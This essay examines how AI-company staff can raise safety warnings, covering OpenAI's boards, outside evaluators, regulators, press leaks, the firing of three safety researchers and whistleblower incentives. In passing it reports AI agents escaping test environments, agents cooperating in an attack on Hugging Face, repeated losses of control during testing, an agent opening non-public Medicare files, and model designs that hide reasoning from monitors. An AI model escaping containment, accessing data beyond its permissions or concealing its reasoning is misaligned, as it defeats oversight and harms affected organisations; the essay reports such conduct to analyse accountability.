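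Some evidence suggests that the employees had identified a real weakness. At the end of October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). A replay is an easy test because the engineers know what they are looking for, but the result suggests that better monitoring could have given the company a day's notice.

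OpenAI also had warnings that didn't depend on staff speaking up. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their test environments. A company that overlooks warnings in its own records may not handle warnings from employees much better.

One case can't show that managers usually ignore warnings. The public hears mostly about the failures, because when a manager listens and postpones a test, newspapers have no scandal to report. But a well-known refusal may discourage other staff from speaking up. Some doctors didn't report an incompetent colleague because they thought nothing would happen if they did, and OpenAI's staff now have more reason to expect the same.

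### The board

In principle, a board can overrule or replace executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding his return and the board's resignation. He soon returned as chief executive. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* adds that he rejoined the board in March 2024 after an investigation. The Washington Post reported that the investigation had given employees no way to share information confidentially.

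Staff had also been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022, according to five people familiar with the matter cited in NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Staff argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's technical secrets fairly easily. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. OpenAI replied that it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

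In August 2026, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. This came nearly four years after the first warnings and a month after the Hugging Face breach. The breach probably influenced the decision more than the warnings did.

Going to the board can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, says OpenAI fired him in 2024 on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported at the time that the company had dismissed him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner says the "leak" was a document of safety ideas that he had checked for secrets and sent to three outside researchers for comments. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

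### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator such as METR can work out whether a technical result is alarming, which a board member or an official often can't. It can also publish a finding that people have some reason to believe. But it has no power to enter a company or demand records, so it sees what the company lets it see.

METR's report on the Hugging Face attack probably had a more visible effect than any other disclosure in 2026. OpenAI agreed to the investigation after the breach, and the published report revealed how many agents had worked together. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times, says the report laid the groundwork for the first national panic over AI safety. But OpenAI limited the inquiry, partly to protect its intellectual property.

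Access has improved somewhat since then. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR staff the access Amodei had promised, and told its own staff to share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some findings.

This channel needs someone inside the organisation who can explain the records, answer questions and argue for more access. Tomek Korbak filled that role at OpenAI, but he no longer works there.

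### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang lost their jobs around the start of October 2026. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR. Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang co-led the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

Korbak and Balesni were also trying to preserve "monitorability". Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers can read this text to catch a model that is planning to misbehave. During the summer, staff at several companies discussed designs that would reason for longer while writing less down. Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni wrote a similar one inside OpenAI. Balesni says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets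 after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began a leak investigation, and its security team called in several people, including the three researchers, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal to disappear. A week later, OpenAI fired the three researchers in simultaneous meetings.

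The researchers have each described the reason OpenAI gave them.

| Researcher | OpenAI's reason, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He had dealt with METR through unsanctioned channels | Talking to METR was his job, and OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation |
| Balesni | He had talked too much to outside safety organisations | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details |
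| Wang | She had repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and reported the one sensitive email she opened by accident |

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies. They denied leaking the story to The Information and said the story had harmed their work. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to let in outside auditors, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They also worried that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak.

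OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement that The Indian Express (2026) reproduces in full. The company said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also claimed to have found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It denied that the decision was related to safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for raising them. It agreed with the letter on the need to preserve monitorability and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

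A spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals. She also said OpenAI had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself. That makes Wang's dismissal harder to understand, unless the company objected to something she did with the access.

### What nobody has proved

OpenAI has not said publicly which information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what harm followed. All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company. Greenblatt, whom METR had hired to help read the logs and has since employed, denies leaking confidential material to The Information.

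The researchers have not proved their side either. Korbak believes OpenAI fired him because he kept warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents. The timing fits that explanation, but it would also fit if OpenAI had been looking for the source of a damaging leak and found in the process that its staff had broken a rule.

Both explanations could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. How OpenAI treated other people who broke the same rule would be useful evidence. If a dozen staff had used Signal to talk to outside investigators and only three outspoken ones lost their jobs, the rule would look like a pretext. The text of the August policy would also help, because OpenAI says its policies are clear and the researchers say the policies were changing during the investigation.

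The missing messages make the dispute harder to resolve because they may have contained the best evidence for either side. Korbak calls disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, which is plausible, but an insider who expects a dispute should use a channel that keeps records to ask what she may share, and request a written answer.

In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, largely because of OpenAI's record. He also accepts that "mishandling information" could mean anything from a pretext to serious misconduct, and that a company may have legal and ethical reasons not to explain. OpenAI's record is a reason to doubt its account, but outsiders can't tell from it what was in these messages.

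Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October and asked for an answer by 13 November. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. Individual members of Congress can't compel a company to reply, though a committee with subpoena power could.

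### What silence after a dismissal shows

The three researchers said nothing publicly for about a week, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Denies Firing Researchers Over AI Safety Warnings*. People who have just lost their jobs often keep quiet on a lawyer's advice or because they hope to negotiate, so the silence was not necessarily a sign of embarrassment.

Suppose 90% of people fired for real misconduct stay silent for a week, as do 80% of those fired on a pretext. Someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance of misconduct at

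0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 53%

The silence so far is weak evidence. It would be stronger if it lasted for years and the person had nothing to lose by speaking, but even then a settlement might bar them from speaking.

The company's silence about the details is similarly weak evidence. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and many employers do the same to avoid lawsuits. Even when a company gives a reason, outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is true. In February 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed a safety executive who had opposed its plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders couldn't tell who was right.

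The silence of the colleagues who remain is harder to interpret, because they may think OpenAI was right or they may be afraid. Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, but if he is right, silence from OpenAI's staff is no longer good evidence that they have nothing to complain about.

### Regulators

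A regulator can demand documents, and a court can order a company to change what it does. The laws described in the previous section protect some staff who report to a regulator, so in theory this is the safest way to take a warning outside the company.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the testing that led to the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company misled the public about how safely it tests its models. OpenAI had admitted to the Attorney General's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which suggests that an official inquiry can obtain facts that the company had not volunteered.

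It also shows the limits of an inquiry. According to the complaint, OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI had said in October that it looked forward to continuing to work with the Attorney General. No court has ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

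The state wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation, the two named defendants would owe $400,000 between them, which is trivial for OpenAI. The court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more.

It isn't public whether an employee's report contributed to the case. The state acted four months after the attack, when the breach was already widely known. The case is some evidence that a regulator can investigate a known incident, but very little evidence that it would act on an evaluator's warning about something that hasn't happened yet.

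### The Medicare files

In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, between ten and forty days later. California alleges that OpenAI's models had accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, so Australia may have learned of the intrusion more than two months after it happened.

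OpenAI could have sent a short notice first and the details later. A company needs some time to work out what its agent did, and a hasty report might be wrong, but Australian officials could have used even a short notice to check their own records and close whatever gap the agent had found. OpenAI said in October that it had notified the organisations affected by its agents, which is true of Australia but doesn't explain the delay.

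An OpenAI employee who knew about the files in August would have had no obvious way to tell the Australians herself, because SB 53's list of recipients includes no foreign government. She could have pressed her managers to send the notice. If her position and the facts met the law's conditions, she could also have told an American authority and hoped it would pass the information on. A foreign government therefore depends heavily on the company to notify it promptly.

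### The press

Staff who talk to a newspaper can show officials what a company left out. The two employees who had warned OpenAI's executives eventually described their emails anonymously to the New York Times. It was too late to prevent the attack, but their account gave Congress a specific question to ask. Casar and his colleagues noticed that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from him on 31 August.

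A journalist usually can't stop a test or judge a biology result. A source can't control what the newspaper prints and has little legal protection, and OpenAI treats leaks to the media as misconduct.

A leak may also harm people other than the leaker. The leak to The Information about Astra led to an investigation in which OpenAI examined the phones of several of the leaker's colleagues. If the three researchers are telling the truth, someone else's leak contributed to the loss of their jobs and damaged their effort to get companies to agree on monitorability. Anyone considering going to a journalist should therefore consider who else the company might suspect.

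### Warnings that reveal no secrets

Staff can also share their views publicly without disclosing inside knowledge. Jacob Coxon, then a researcher at Anthropic, called METR's report on the Hugging Face attack "a bit of a 'holy s—' moment". Days later he resigned with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers think their products have a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, has collected testimonies from other AI company staff.

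David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, left the company after three and a half years and wrote in The Atlantic that its culture was broken. In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he argues that AI development now needs redundancy like that of airports and nuclear power stations, where one tired mechanic can't cause a disaster. He did not give test results or name a model.

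These statements are much easier to justify than a leak, since they hardly conflict with a promise of confidentiality and give an attacker nothing to use. They are also much less useful to an official, who learns from Coxon that a well-placed researcher is frightened, but not what any particular model can do or how to prepare for it.

Staff disclosures are not always independent evidence. METR's public report influenced Coxon, so his alarm was not a completely separate reason to worry for anyone who had already read it. His resignation did add evidence that someone with inside knowledge had read the report and didn't think it exaggerated.

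It is hard to say how much such warnings achieve. After Coxon resigned, Amodei and Altman both endorsed the idea of pacing AI development, but METR's report had appeared shortly before, and more than a thousand staff had already signed the July statement on the same subject. Coxon probably made the facts harder to ignore, and a statement of belief may not be able to do more than that.

The number of people speaking also matters. By the autumn the July statement had 1,386 signatures, 394 of them from OpenAI staff. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8–10% of employees at the leading companies. Signing with so many others is safer than speaking alone, although it didn't save Wang's job. We can't infer the views of the other 90% from this figure, since some may disagree with the statement and others may be cautious about signing it. Collected testimonies don't show what staff in general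 think either, because the people who agree to give one are probably more worried than their colleagues.

### What became of the Right to Warn letter?

Thirteen people signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* in June 2024. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to give his name. The letter asked companies to make four commitments.

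| Commitment | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements against criticism over risks, and no threats to vested equity | OpenAI dropped such terms in 2024, but some DeepMind staff in Britain still had a lifetime ban on criticising Google |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | California requires an anonymous internal route at large developers, but staff have no general right to consult independent experts |
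| Freedom to criticise openly while protecting trade secrets | Staff often criticise their employers in public, though some at OpenAI are reportedly now afraid to |
| No retaliation against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes fail | OpenAI still forbids it, and EU law protects it only in some cases |

The letter contributed little to the first change, because OpenAI had already backed down over equity in May 2024. The second came partly from legislation. The fourth has made the least progress, which is understandable, since it would mean letting employees decide when their company's procedures have failed.

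Korbak's case is the hardest test of the third commitment. He had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does", and that he was very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI insists that his criticism had nothing to do with his dismissal. Even if that is true, a colleague considering a similar post can't verify it and may keep quiet.

### How often do whistleblowers suffer?

The AI cases are too few to give a reliable rate, and the best-known figures come from corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), by Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of the cases, the media 13%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person claimed to have been fired, forced out or given significantly different duties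 as a result.

The study covers only frauds that became public, so the 82% figure doesn't measure the risk to every employee who raises a concern. The study leaves out people whose managers quietly fixed the problem and people whose companies silenced them. The figure also relies on the employees' own claims, and those who stayed anonymous may have fared better.

The study also found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where whistleblowers can often earn a financial reward, against 14% in industries where such rewards are rarely available. American law gives whistleblowers a share of what the government recovers from companies that defraud it, and many healthcare frauds qualify because the government pays so many medical bills. Healthcare differs in other ways too, but this is reasonable evidence that staff speak up more when they aren't certain to lose financially.

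Disclosing a dangerous AI capability rarely leads to a payment that a whistleblower could share. A whistleblower who received 30% of the largest penalty under SB 53 would get $300,000, which could be less than a year's pay for a senior researcher. A reward large enough to replace the earnings from a career would need another source of money, such as a levy on AI companies. It would also have to depend on the quality of the evidence, because rewarding any alarming claim would encourage false alarms.

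### Can anyone demand a career?

Most people think there are limits to what morality can require. Someone must pull a drowning child from a pond even if it means getting her suit wet, but it is much less clear that she must give up her profession for a small chance of preventing a disaster. If going public regularly ends careers, it seems admirable for an evaluator to do it, but not normally obligatory.

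One reply is that some jobs involve a duty to accept serious risks. A firefighter, for example, can't refuse to enter every dangerous building. Evaluators also choose their work, often for very high pay, and know they might find something alarming. A well-known researcher with savings can probably find another job, perhaps at a nonprofit. It would be odd to excuse her when a badly paid factory inspector would have a stronger claim to the same excuse.

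A fire brigade trains and equips its firefighters and looks after those who get hurt, whereas an evaluator may not even know whom she is allowed to call. Disclosure is also riskier for some staff than for others. A foreign employee on an American H-1B work visa normally has up to 60 days after losing her job to find another employer, change her status or leave the country. The same duty to disclose therefore exposes her to far more risk than a millionaire colleague with a green card.

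Fires are also dangerous whatever anyone decides, while a whistleblower is mainly in danger from people who could choose not to punish her. This doesn't make her loss any smaller, but it affects who can fairly complain if she stays silent. A company that dismisses people for speaking can't blame her, and legislators who could easily have protected her have less right to complain than the people she might have saved.

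It is therefore more reasonable to require staff to report if they are protected from the consequences. Suppose the evaluator earns $400,000 a year and thinks reporting carries a 30% chance of losing her job and being out of work for a year. Her expected loss is $120,000. If a fund replaced 80% of her pay during that year, her expected loss would fall to $24,000. She might still lose friends and reputation, but a duty to report would be much easier to defend. The money would have to arrive quickly, because she couldn't wait for compensation from a four-year lawsuit to pay her rent.

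The dismissed researchers asked for clear written rules about working with outsiders, which OpenAI could easily provide. The rules should name the people and channels that staff may use, and set a deadline for answering requests for permission. They would also protect the company, because an employee who ignored them could no longer say that she had to guess what was allowed.

At present, a dismissed employee may be able to clear her name only by revealing the information her employer accuses her of mishandling. Rules alone won't settle a dispute about whether she broke them. Companies would also need to accept an independent reviewer who can read the evidence from both sides, order reinstatement, and publish a conclusion without revealing confidential information.
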